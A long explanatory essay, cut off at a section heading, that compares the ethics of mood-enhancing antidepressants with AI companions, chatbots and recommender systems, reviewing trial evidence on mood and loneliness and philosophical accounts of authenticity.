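# What the ethics of mood-enhancing drugs implies for AI systems that shape emotion

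## What is being compared, and why compare it?

Mood enhancement means improving the mood of someone who has no disorder. People have long used alcohol and opium for this, but the modern ethical debate began in the late 1980s, when the antidepressant Prozac reached American patients. Some of them reported feeling better than they had before they fell ill. Psychiatrists and philosophers then began to ask whether healthy people should take such a drug, and what would be wrong with doing so.

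Software now also changes how people feel. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT are often used the same way. Recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or songs a person is shown, can affect feelings even when nobody intended them to. People use these products without a doctor's involvement, and most of them are not patients. The debate about mood-enhancing drugs, which began thirty years earlier, was about roughly this situation.

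An emotion is about something, as grief is about a death, while a mood is a general orientation that influences many emotions. The term "affect" covers both. Antidepressants work mainly on mood. A chatbot or a feed more often acts first on an emotion, such as brief comfort or anger, which may or may not change the underlying mood.

### Better than well

The American psychiatrist Peter Kramer gave the debate the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology." In *Incidental Enhancement*, Kramer (2009) traced it to a column he wrote for the *Psychiatric Times* in March 1990. Rangel (2007), in *Cosmetic Psychopharmacology and the Goals of Medicine*, credits Kramer's 1993 bestseller *Listening to Prozac*, where most readers first saw the phrase.

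The column described depressed patients who recovered on the new drug and then seemed to become livelier and more decisive than they had been before the illness. One was an architect whose paranoia had cleared up on Prozac. He called himself "better than well", since his memory and concentration seemed sharper than before and he obsessed less. Kramer then imagined the architect coming back, not depressed, but wanting to take Prozac for a while to get an important project under way. He asked what the doctor should do.

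Cosmetic psychopharmacology is Kramer's name for using psychiatric drugs to move a well person from one normal state to another, preferred one. He modeled the idea on plastic surgery, where the same operation can be medical or cosmetic depending on its purpose. *Listening to Prozac* used other patients to develop the question of whether to prescribe drugs this way. One woman recovered from compulsive hair-pulling and also became less self-destructive in her social life. Kramer suggested that a scrupulous doctor might have had to warn her about contentment as a side effect.

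These cases are weak evidence about the drug. They are one clinician's observations of people who had been ill, and Kramer himself cautioned that new drugs sometimes arrive with reports of extraordinary changes. Trials are needed to show whether antidepressants improve the mood of healthy people. But the ethical question does not depend on how well Prozac works, because Kramer offered the architect's request as a thought experiment about more specific and more powerful future drugs. In 2009 he told his audience that these better drugs had mostly failed to appear.

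### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy treats a disorder and aims to restore health, while enhancement improves some state or ability in a person who has no disorder. Some cases are easy to classify. Rangel discusses Larry, a hypothetical car salesman who is healthy and usually quietly happy but wants Prozac because he thinks it will help him sell more cars. Prescribing it to him would be enhancement because he has no disorder to treat.

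Linda, another of Rangel's hypothetical patients, is harder to classify. She has been shy and despondent since childhood, whatever her circumstances. She takes up meditation, finds that her gloom gets in the way, and asks for an antidepressant. She has no clinical diagnosis, so strictly by the definition her prescription would be cosmetic. Pamela Bjorklund, whose 2005 article Rangel reviews, considered it clinical because Linda suffers, relieving suffering is a proper aim of medicine, and her melancholy may turn out to have a physiological cause. But this reasoning could turn almost anyone whose unhappiness a pill relieves into a patient. Bjorklund accepted that some low moods call for psychotherapy or a vacation instead of a prescription, but she also held that the patient is the final judge of her own suffering, which makes that limit hard to enforce.

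No test can settle Linda's case. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, pointed out that temperaments run along a continuous spectrum from cheerful to gloomy, and that doctors diagnose depression by its symptoms because they have no blood test or brain scan for it. Diagnoses also widen once drugs can relieve milder forms of a condition, which Kramer named "diagnostic bracket creep." He later decided that part of this widening was legitimate, because research had tied even minor depression to risks for the rest of the body. Some of what had looked cosmetic in 1990 had become ordinary treatment.

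The distinction is less useful for predicting who will get an AI product than who will get a drug. A doctor has to form some view of whether Linda is ill before writing a prescription, but she can start using a companion app without any such assessment. Some people who confide in chatbots do have a disorder, and for them psychotherapy or medical treatment is the better comparison. The enhancement debate applies to people like Larry and, more awkwardly, to people like Linda.

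### How the three technologies work

Prozac is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, or SSRI. Serotonin is one of the chemical messengers that nerve cells release to signal to one another. It crosses the gap to the next cell, binds to it and activates it, and the brain then takes it back up for reuse. An SSRI blocks this reuptake, which leaves more serotonin available to the receiving cell. It is called selective because it leaves other messengers largely alone. How this improves mood is much less clear. The President's Council noted that serotonin is not a euphoriant, so more of it does not simply produce more pleasure, and that the change might come from a slow development in the brain or another downstream effect. In his 2009 lecture, Kramer favoured the idea that antidepressants help to restore the growth and connection of nerve cells. An indirect route like this would fit with the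 weeks that patients usually wait to feel a difference.

An AI companion runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model takes in the conversation so far, along with any instructions the company has written about the character it should play, and generates a reply piece by piece. Developers usually refine the model beforehand through what the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes as rewarded trial and error, in which the model earns a reward for the kind of response people prefer. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, had only scripted answers triggered by keywords. A modern companion adapts because the user's words are part of its input. Earlier messages shape the next reply, and a memory feature can add details from past conversations. Some developers also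 train their systems on users' conversations, so the habits of many people gradually shape the replies each user gets.

People use companion apps and general chatbots in overlapping ways, so "companion" seems to describe a way of using a chatbot at least as much as a kind of product. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 heavy users and interviewed 30. Half of those surveyed used ChatGPT and half used Replika, an app that lets people choose their companion's name, avatar and type of relationship. Some people confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. The researchers recruited only people who spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, so the study doesn't show how common this overlap is among casual users.

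A recommender system faces a different task: it has far more items than anyone could look through. A typical system makes a rough first pass to find some hundreds of candidates, for instance posts from accounts the person follows or videos that people with similar histories watched. A second model then estimates how this person would respond to each one, and the system adds the estimates into a score:

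score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(hide) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chooses, with a negative weight for unwelcome responses such as hiding a post. The posts with the highest scores usually go to the top. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A pleasant holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3. An infuriating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.65, so it goes first. The score doesn't measure how the person feels, though the order of the posts may well affect how they feel. Whatever the person does next becomes data for the following round.

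### How many people use AI for emotional support

Survey figures range from 4% to about a third, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. The narrowest questions produced the lowest numbers. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that about half of them used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives 4% for companionship. Use for emotional support falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

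Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a higher figure, 27% of US adults who use the internet, and covers a wider range of behaviour, including seeking advice on important life issues and role-playing situations they might encounter. A third of this group considered the chatbot a friend. Half said that talking to it made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, according to a Korean news report on the survey by 김 (2026), *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*. This self-reported improvement is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring mood.

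In Britain, 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found 31% among regular users of language models, who are more enthusiastic than the public. The numbers are high among young people across countries. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes the news site 404 Media. About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of them have the companion in addition to human friends.

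Excluding people who tried it only once or twice, about one adult in ten is a fair estimate for both countries. In 2003, the President's Council cited a poll suggesting that one in eight American adults took an SSRI, mostly for diagnosed illness. That share is similar, though taking a pill every day is a bigger commitment than sometimes asking a chatbot for advice. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots this way, yet 49% of them said in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that chatbots hurt people who turn to them for loneliness. None of these figures covers recommender systems. Hardly anyone would describe scrolling through a feed as seeking emotional support, even when it changes how they feel.

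### When an argument about drugs carries over

Few writers have compared emotional AI with mood drugs directly. One is the philosopher Robert Hanna, whose *Addicted to Chatbots* (2023) claimed that ChatGPT is highly addictive "in just the way" that various mood-altering or hallucinogenic drugs are. He likened OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to New-Path, the organisation in Philip K. Dick's novel *A Scanner Darkly* that runs drug clinics while secretly supplying the drug. Hanna based his claim about addiction on informal observation and one earlier study of chatbots, which is little evidence for so close a likeness. Addiction is also only one of the worries about mood enhancement.

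Others have made similar comparisons. Bloom (2025) compared loneliness with pain in a New Yorker essay, *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*. He argued that both are meant to prompt action, but that it is humane to let an AI comfort people who cannot act on the signal, such as some of the elderly. On this view, an AI companion is more like a painkiller than an antidepressant. Nyholm (2023) asked whether AI could be a form of cognitive enhancement, so the enhancement debate already includes AI as an aid to thinking.

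Kramer complained in 2009 that a new literature on "cosmetic neurology" had spent five years repeating his arguments, down to the comparisons with plastic surgery and sport, without referring to them. The debate about AI companions could easily repeat the arguments about mood drugs in the same way, which is a practical reason to make the comparison with those drugs properly.

A loose resemblance between pills and chatbots will not support any conclusion, though. An argument by analogy has a definite structure:

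1. Using a certain drug to feel better is objectionable.
2. What makes it objectionable is some feature F.
3. Using a certain AI system to feel better also has F.
4. So using the AI system is objectionable in the same respect, unless something else about it removes the objection.

The same form works for arguments in a drug's favour. Most disagreements are about steps 2 and 3. In Kramer's worry about competition, for example, F is a competitive advantage that puts pressure on everyone else. Athletes who would rather not take steroids may feel that they have to because their rivals do, and Larry's colleagues could end up in the same position if Prozac really helped sell cars. A person who talks to an AI companion to feel less alone gains no advantage over the neighbours, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to companions. It would apply if employers began to expect their staff to keep cheerful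 with an app.

In other cases step 3 is an empirical question. Kramer observed that American doctors restrict amphetamines because the drugs are habituating and cause paranoia, and that the boundary might move if chemists found versions with few side effects. Only evidence about users can show whether AI companions are habit-forming in a comparable sense. Neither Kramer nor the President's Council was writing about chatbots, so applying their arguments to AI is always an inference. Step 3 is the part of that inference that needs defending.

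Differences between the technologies matter for the same reason, and a difference can strengthen an objection as well as weaken it. These are the main ones:

| | SSRI | AI companion or general chatbot | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it carry content? | No. It acts on brain chemistry and is not about anything. | Yes. It produces words, often about the user's own situation. | Yes, mostly content that other people made. |
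| Does it adapt to the person? | No. A doctor can change the dose or switch drugs. | Yes, with each message, and across conversations if it has a memory. | Yes, as the person clicks, watches or skips. |
| Who sets the dose? | A doctor prescribes it, and the patient decides whether to take it. | The user, within limits and prompts that the company designs. | The user decides when to stop, and the company's system decides what comes next. |
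| Who can change the product after people adopt it? | The manufacturer, but a new active ingredient needs fresh approval. | The company, at any time and for all users at once. | The company, for example by changing the weights. |

The difference in the last row has already affected people. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. As Manoli and colleagues recount, users complained so widely that the company temporarily brought it back and began making its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". Patients on Prozac have had no comparable experience, because the active ingredient is still the fluoxetine that Kramer prescribed in 1990.

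## Do antidepressants or AI systems make well people feel better?

Larry, the hypothetical car salesman, wants Prozac because he expects it to work on a healthy person. Most objections to mood enhancement rest on the same assumption, since a drug that leaves mood unchanged cannot make anyone falsely content. Testing that assumption requires a study of people without a disorder, with a comparison group and enough time for an effect to appear or wear off. Few studies of drugs or chatbots meet all these conditions.

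### Antidepressants in healthy volunteers

The best-known experiment gave Kramer some support. In *Selective alteration of personality and social behavior by serotonergic intervention* (1998), Brian Knutson and colleagues gave 51 healthy volunteers either the SSRI paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. The volunteers on paroxetine became less hostile, had fewer negative feelings in general, and cooperated more when solving a puzzle with a partner. Their positive feelings did not increase, so "better than well" does not quite describe the effect.

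In *Alteration of Personality by Serotonergic Intervention*, a letter to the American Journal of Psychiatry, other psychiatrists doubted that the result would hold up. They cited another 1998 experiment, in which Gelfin and colleagues gave healthy volunteers ordinary clinical doses of fluoxetine (Prozac) and found no such effect. The psychiatrists also complained that researchers had not repeated the personality tests after people stopped taking the drug, so nobody knew whether any change lasted.

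*Antidepressants for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* (Repantis, Schlattmann and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 135 articles describing 187 controlled trials of modern antidepressants in healthy people, with about 18 participants per trial. Most of the trials tested a single dose, even though patients usually take the drugs for weeks before they improve. Single doses had no effect on mood. In a later trial, *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions*, volunteers felt more excited after one dose of escitalopram, but this had passed by the end of the session.

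Repeated doses looked more promising. Fourteen studies measured mood over a course of treatment, which lasted 17 days on average. At the first two assessments, the people on the drug felt no better than those on placebo by any margin that ruled out chance. At the third and last assessment there was a difference of 0.51 in the drug's favour. This is a standardised difference:

d = (average on the drug − average on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

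The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.51 means about 70% of people on the drug feel better than the average person on placebo. That would be a substantial effect in healthy people.

The figure is probably too high, though. Many studies published no numbers, often because they had found no effect, so Repantis and colleagues could not include them in the calculation. Their category of mood also included anxiety, aggression and even how volunteers got on with a roommate, so an improvement need not mean that anyone felt happier. In most of the trials the same people took the drug and the placebo in turn, so they may have guessed from side effects such as nausea which one they were taking. In one small trial of fluoxetine, the volunteers had grown more discontented by the fourth day, and in another they felt less content and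 less sociable.

Longer trials might have settled the question, because the effect seemed to grow with time, but only one trial lasted six weeks, the usual length for a test on patients. Repantis and colleagues wrote that antidepressants "seem to be able to heighten mood" in people who are not depressed, but concluded that there was "little evidence so far" for the popular belief that the drugs do so. The cautious conclusion fits the data better, but there is too little evidence to rule out a real effect.

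This uncertainty affects the line between therapy and enhancement. If antidepressants lift mood only in depressed people, they correct a fault, and a well person has nothing to gain from them. *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?*, a 2006 essay, casts doubt on this reading, partly because psychiatrists' depression scales are a poor way to tell whether a drug has acted specifically on mood.

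Most of the stronger drugs Kramer anticipated had not arrived by 2009, and evidence on existing drugs has grown slowly since. In *Focus on neuroenhancement*, Massa, Palermo and colleagues (2022) still called the literature on enhancement drugs "meagre."

### Emotional blunting

Patients with depression often report that SSRIs blunt their emotions, so that everything matters to them less. If the drugs do the same to healthy people, they could reduce distress without making anyone happier.

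*Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the more careful tests. For 26 days on average, 32 healthy volunteers took 20 mg of escitalopram a day, a normal clinical dose, and 34 others took a placebo. Both groups answered questionnaires about depressive symptoms, anxiety, personality and sexual function, among other things. The only difference in their answers was that people on escitalopram had more trouble reaching orgasm, by 0.68 standard deviations. Nothing in the questionnaires suggested that the drug had improved their mood.

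It did seem to change how they responded to rewards. In one task, people choose repeatedly between options, and the better option pays off most of the time but not always. Partway through, the odds switch. Langley and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices. In simplified form, a model of this kind has two steps:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

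Here α is the learning rate, or how quickly a person updates their opinion of an option, and β is reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly that opinion guides their next choice. Suppose someone has come to value A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. They pick A 88% of the time if their β is 5, but only 69% of the time if it is 2, even though they have learned the same thing about A and B.

Langley and colleagues estimated that β was 2.77 lower on escitalopram (90% interval 0.40 to 5.29), while learning rates were about the same in both groups. Simple error counts showed no difference, so this finding depends on the model. But in a second task, which the researchers analysed differently, people on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded, which is consistent with a lower β.

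Langley and colleagues suggest that lower reinforcement sensitivity may be the blunting that patients describe. That is plausible, but it infers what life feels like from choices in a laboratory game, and the questionnaires showed no sign that the volunteers felt duller. The trial also cannot rule out a modest improvement in mood, because with 66 people it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size that Repantis and colleagues calculated.

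Brain scans give the blunting hypothesis some support. In *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli*, McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010) gave the SSRI citalopram to some of 45 healthy people for a week. The sight and taste of chocolate then produced less activity in brain areas that respond to reward. Reboxetine, an antidepressant that acts on a different chemical messenger, did not have this effect in the ventral striatum, one of the main reward areas.

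Antidepressants may also weaken the effect of punishment on well people. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, 64 healthy volunteers took escitalopram or a placebo, and those on the drug learned less from punishment. The dose, length and design match those of the study by Langley and colleagues so closely that the volunteers were probably largely the same people. That would make this more a second analysis of one trial than a replication.

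Another experiment with 64 healthy people had more encouraging results. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, an SSRI strengthened a positive bias in how volunteers processed rewards, which the researchers thought might lift mood after a delay. If so, three weeks could be too short to see the benefit. Nobody has yet reconciled this finding with the evidence for blunting.

### Chatbots over minutes and weeks

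Chatbot experiments mostly measure loneliness, which can persist even when someone's mood improves for an evening. The usual questionnaire, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, includes items on experiences such as feeling left out or lacking companionship.

The most favourable results come from short experiments. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes with an AI chatbot, a chatbot posing as a human, another person or YouTube, or doing nothing. The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, and more than YouTube or doing nothing. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The comparison with humans is slightly weaker because assignment wasn't fully random. If the software couldn't find someone a human partner within a minute, it moved that person to the chatbot posing as a human.

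De Freitas and colleagues also had people use an AI companion every day for a week. The chats kept bringing relief, but the benefit did not build up from day to day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of the field, describes this relief as acute and not durable.

A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia was less favourable to the chatbot. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things each day: text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Sam's instructions were to listen actively, show empathy and be a positive, supportive friend. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among the students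 who texted each other and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, which was no better than journaling.

Yet the students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). This is the trial's most useful result for judging AI as a mood enhancer, because the same students felt less bad after using the chatbot but remained about as lonely as before.

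Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the difference. Students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person, and Li suspects that they benefited from caring for someone as well as being cared for. De Freitas offers other explanations. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and a fellow student can help someone make other friends. It is also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as many commercial companions do. Any of these could have favored the human partners. First-year students also have unusually good chances of meeting people, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks that companions might still help more isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

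Results depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. In a six-week trial that De Freitas describes in the 2026 review, students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and reported higher well-being than students who got no app. But the benefit may have come partly or entirely from having a new daily activity and expecting it to help. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), where the control group played word games, daily chats with Replika made no overall difference to loneliness.

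Drug trials control imperfectly for expectations by giving the comparison group a placebo. In the escitalopram trial, 53% of the people on the drug guessed correctly that they were taking it, while only 16% of the placebo group thought they were. A chatbot trial can't hide from people that they are having a conversation. It can only hide who or what they are talking to, as De Freitas and colleagues did in one of their groups. An apparently large effect of a chatbot may therefore owe a good deal to expectations, which a drug trial would have subtracted.

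The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a larger trial in March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about a thousand people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether using one is better than not using one. It attracted attention for finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is a correlation, because participants largely decided how much to use ChatGPT. Lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

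At the same time, OpenAI published a study of ordinary ChatGPT use that combined an automated analysis of conversations with a user survey. Signs of emotional engagement were rare overall and concentrated in a small group of people. An average over all users could therefore show little harm or benefit even if the effects on this group were large.

Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, has the strongest clinical result. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it for four weeks with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Depressive symptoms fell by about half among the depressed participants who used it, a clearly larger drop than in a waiting-list group. Waiting-list comparisons tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, for the same reason as comparisons with nothing. More importantly, these participants had symptoms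 to treat, so the trial doesn't show what a chatbot would do for Larry, just as a trial of Prozac in depressed patients wouldn't show what Prozac would do for him.

Most of the studies of companion chatbots don't screen out people with a disorder, whereas drug studies in healthy volunteers do. Their average results therefore probably include some people for whom the chatbot is a kind of treatment, along with many for whom it isn't.

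### A year of companion use

Researchers have mostly studied longer use by following people who had already chosen to use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. The survey asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they told the chatbots about themselves. It measured well-being with questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support.

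Sustained companion use was associated with lower well-being, but the link between initial use and later well-being was small and indirect. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers had allowed for earlier well-being and current use. Instead, heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey tended to feel worse. For intensity of use, this indirect association was −0.03, meaning that someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route.

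Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chatbots displace human contact. The idea is simple: time and attention that go to a chatbot are no longer available for other people, whose company does more good. The calculation multiplies two associations. People with one standard deviation more intensive use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 more well-being:

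−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Again the number is small, and the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and well-being. The same pattern would appear if some people had lost friends or moved to a new city, felt worse, and then turned to Character.AI for company. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that in-person contact fell after chatbot use rose, preferably in an experiment where they changed that use themselves.

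In an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Users who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than others, but more intensive use in general went with higher well-being. Lonely people's reasons for using a chatbot may therefore account for much of what looks like harm from using it.

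The 2026 study also lost 63% of its original sample, which makes its results harder to interpret. Much of this loss had nothing to do with chatbots, because about 60% of the first group were no longer active on the website where the researchers had recruited them. But people who used chatbots intensively and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return. If many heavy users with high well-being dropped out, the remaining data would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it helps only with the differences they had measured.

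Everyone in the sample had also started as a user. The closest thing to a comparison group is the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey, but they chose to stop. The study can't show how the same people would have fared without Character.AI, which someone deciding whether to use it would want to know.

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, which gives a better view of the order of events. 404 Media reports that higher chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and vice versa. Both associations were small and about equally strong. Folk declined to call this a spiral because other changes in people's lives could be driving both. The study is still the best evidence so far that the relationship runs in both directions, and it makes displacement seem somewhat more likely than the Character.AI survey does alone.

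### Why the short and long results differ

The experiments that favour chatbots and the surveys that raise concerns about them are mostly compatible. Someone can feel heard in a fifteen-minute conversation, but losing touch with a friend takes longer. If companions do displace human contact, the harm would build up over months, and a short experiment would record only the immediate relief. Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food," which tastes good but is less nourishing.

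The studies also compare chatbots with different alternatives. Talking to a chatbot seems to be better than sitting alone doing nothing, but it is probably a poor substitute for texting a classmate. Most lonely evenings presumably fall between these cases, and no study has established what users of companion chatbots would otherwise be doing.

Self-selection makes the long-term results look worse. Lonely people are more likely to use chatbots for company, so some of the unhappiness found in surveys of users was there before the chatbot. Randomised trials avoid this problem by spreading lonely people roughly equally across groups. On balance, the evidence suggests that companion chatbots bring short-term relief, do little or nothing for lasting loneliness on average, and may do slight harm when people use them heavily for a long time.

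Any effect antidepressants have on healthy people's mood appears only after repeated doses and may still be growing when the trials end, whereas a chatbot's effect appears in the first session and does not accumulate. Researchers therefore need longer trials of antidepressants to find out whether they benefit healthy people at all, and longer trials of chatbots to find out whether the benefit outweighs the harms.

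### How well "mood enhancer" fits

The term "mood-enhancing" mostly doesn't fit SSRIs. They may reduce negative feelings in some healthy people, but there is no good evidence that they reliably make such people happier, and some evidence that they weaken the response to rewards. A drug that makes both good and bad things matter less could still be worth taking for someone like Linda, whose gloom gets in her way, but it would be an odd choice for Larry, who is already happy and wants more drive.

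Chatbots fit the term "mood enhancer" slightly better than antidepressants in one respect, because people without a diagnosis do feel better after using them. But the improvement is usually in a passing emotion. Researchers have barely studied the effect on underlying mood, and lasting loneliness hardly changes. "Comfort" is a more accurate word for this effect, and Bloom's comparison with a painkiller suits it better than Kramer's with cosmetic surgery.

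All of these results are averages, and Kramer never claimed that Prozac transformed everyone. A drug that greatly helped one healthy person in ten and did nothing for the rest would have an average effect too small for most of these trials to detect. An AI companion that changed the lives of a few heavy users, for better or worse, would be similarly hard to detect. The ethical arguments about deep and lasting changes of mood apply to such people, if they exist, and to stronger products that may come later. For typical users today, the arguments about repeated small doses of relief matter most.

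## Is a mood raised by a drug or a machine still one's own?

Tess, one of Kramer's patients, described herself as "not myself" after she stopped taking Prozac, although she had lived without it for most of her life. Another patient, Philip, felt well on the drug for months and hated it, because the good mood seemed phony to him. Both were judging Prozac by what philosophers call authenticity, or being true to oneself, rather than by how pleasant it felt.

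For *The Importance of Feeling Authentic on Antidepressants*, Browne (2018) interviewed 37 women with major depression or bipolar disorder and found the same division. One, whom she calls Wendy, said that "the medication wasn't me", because an outside agent had altered how she thought and behaved. Women like Wendy gave up drugs that had improved their mood. Others felt more like themselves on medication, and some felt that they were always themselves, with or without it. Browne thinks the sense of being in control explains all these answers. Wendy felt that the drug controlled her, while the women who welcomed medication felt that it had restored control they had lost. Philosophers had usually assumed that a choice is autonomous to the extent that it reflects the real self, but Browne suggests that feeling authentic depends on feeling in control.

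Some people who give up medication describe a loss of feeling, which is worse than a loss of control. In *I want to live life, not just be in it!*, a 2025 study of people reducing or stopping psychiatric drugs, a woman called Hannah recalled having no feelings for her children or her partner while knowing that she loved them. Everyone in the study had decided to cut down, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most. In *‘In my life antidepressants have been…’* (Gibson, Cartwright and Read, 2016), 54% of 1,747 antidepressant users in New Zealand described their experience positively, 16% negatively and 28% in mixed terms. The question was about the drugs in general, so the answers don't show how many people felt like Tess or like Wendy.

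Nearly all this testimony comes from patients, who can say that an illness had hidden their real self and that the drug uncovered it. A well person such as Larry, the car salesman, has no illness to blame for how he was before.

### Discovering a self or creating one

Whether a mood is one's own depends on what counts as the self, and philosophers have given two main answers. On the self-discovery view, each person has a true self, a set of traits that define who they are whether or not they approve of them. Living authentically means expressing those traits, or at least not giving them up under pressure. *Authenticity* (2014), an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Alexandre Erler, traces this idea to Rousseau, Herder and the Romantics, who treated a person's inner nature as the best guide to how to live. The true self can include acquired traits, and it can change. In *Authenticity and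 the Ethics of Self-Change* (2013), Erler imagines someone who has spent years becoming honest and whose new friends press her to give up her honesty. Doing so could betray her true self, even though she wasn't born with the trait.

On the self-creation view, there is no ready-made self to be true to. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people are free to decide what they become and deceive themselves when they deny it. The philosopher David DeGrazia defends a more moderate version, which accepts that genes and upbringing limit what anyone can become. In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), he argued that someone can be true to herself while transforming herself. He later considered five characteristics that people might think nobody should alter and, according to *Identification with Change* (2023), concluded that none is off limits to someone who autonomously identifies with the change.

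The two views disagree about traits that a person rejects. Linda, Rangel's hypothetical patient, has been gloomy since childhood and doesn't want to be. On the self-discovery view, her gloom could be part of who she is. DeGrazia would say that it isn't, because she doesn't identify with it, and that Prozac could remove it without betraying who she is.

Some of the worry about losing oneself rests on an ambiguity. The President's Council on Bioethics wrote that nobody would want happiness if it meant having to "become someone else". This could refer to a change in numerical identity, which makes someone the same individual at two different times, or in narrative identity, the characteristics and roles that answer the question of who someone is. No antidepressant changes numerical identity. A drug may well change narrative identity, but so may a divorce or a religious conversion, and hardly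 anyone objects to those merely because the person changed.

DeGrazia's theory gives exact conditions, which Erler sets out. A person acts autonomously when:

1. she does something because she prefers to do it;
2. she has this preference because she identifies with it and wants to have it;
3. she has not come to identify with it mainly through influences that she would find alienating if she reflected on them carefully.

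An authentic project of self-creation must be autonomous in this sense and also honest, meaning that the person presents herself accurately to others and to herself. DeGrazia's example of dishonesty is an East Coast schoolboy who puts on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana.

The first two conditions come from a tradition associated with Harry Frankfurt. Suppose two people accept a cigarette. One is trying to quit and wishes she didn't want it, while the other has weighed the risks and is happy to be a smoker. Only the second acts on a desire she endorses, and for Frankfurt the choice is her own because she endorses that desire wholeheartedly.

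Condition 3 deals with a case that Frankfurt's account gets wrong. Erler describes a man who has spent ten years in a sect that brainwashes its members. He obeys the guru, gives him money, and fully endorses his wish to do so. His relatives then get him away for two weeks, and after talking to outsiders he concludes that the sect exploited his need to belong. On Frankfurt's account, his ten years of obedience were authentic because he had no reservations at the time, but on DeGrazia's they weren't, because he rejected the influence once he could think about it. DeGrazia's account uses a form of endorsement on reflection, which tests whether a well-informed person would approve of an influence on them after thinking it over.

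Philosophers designed these tests for choices and actions, not moods, as Erler points out in *Authenticity*. The distinction matters for enhancement because Larry's decision to take Prozac could meet every one of DeGrazia's conditions, and he could still find, like Wendy, that the resulting mood felt foreign. He would then have to decide whether to keep taking it.

### Whether the choice between the views can be avoided

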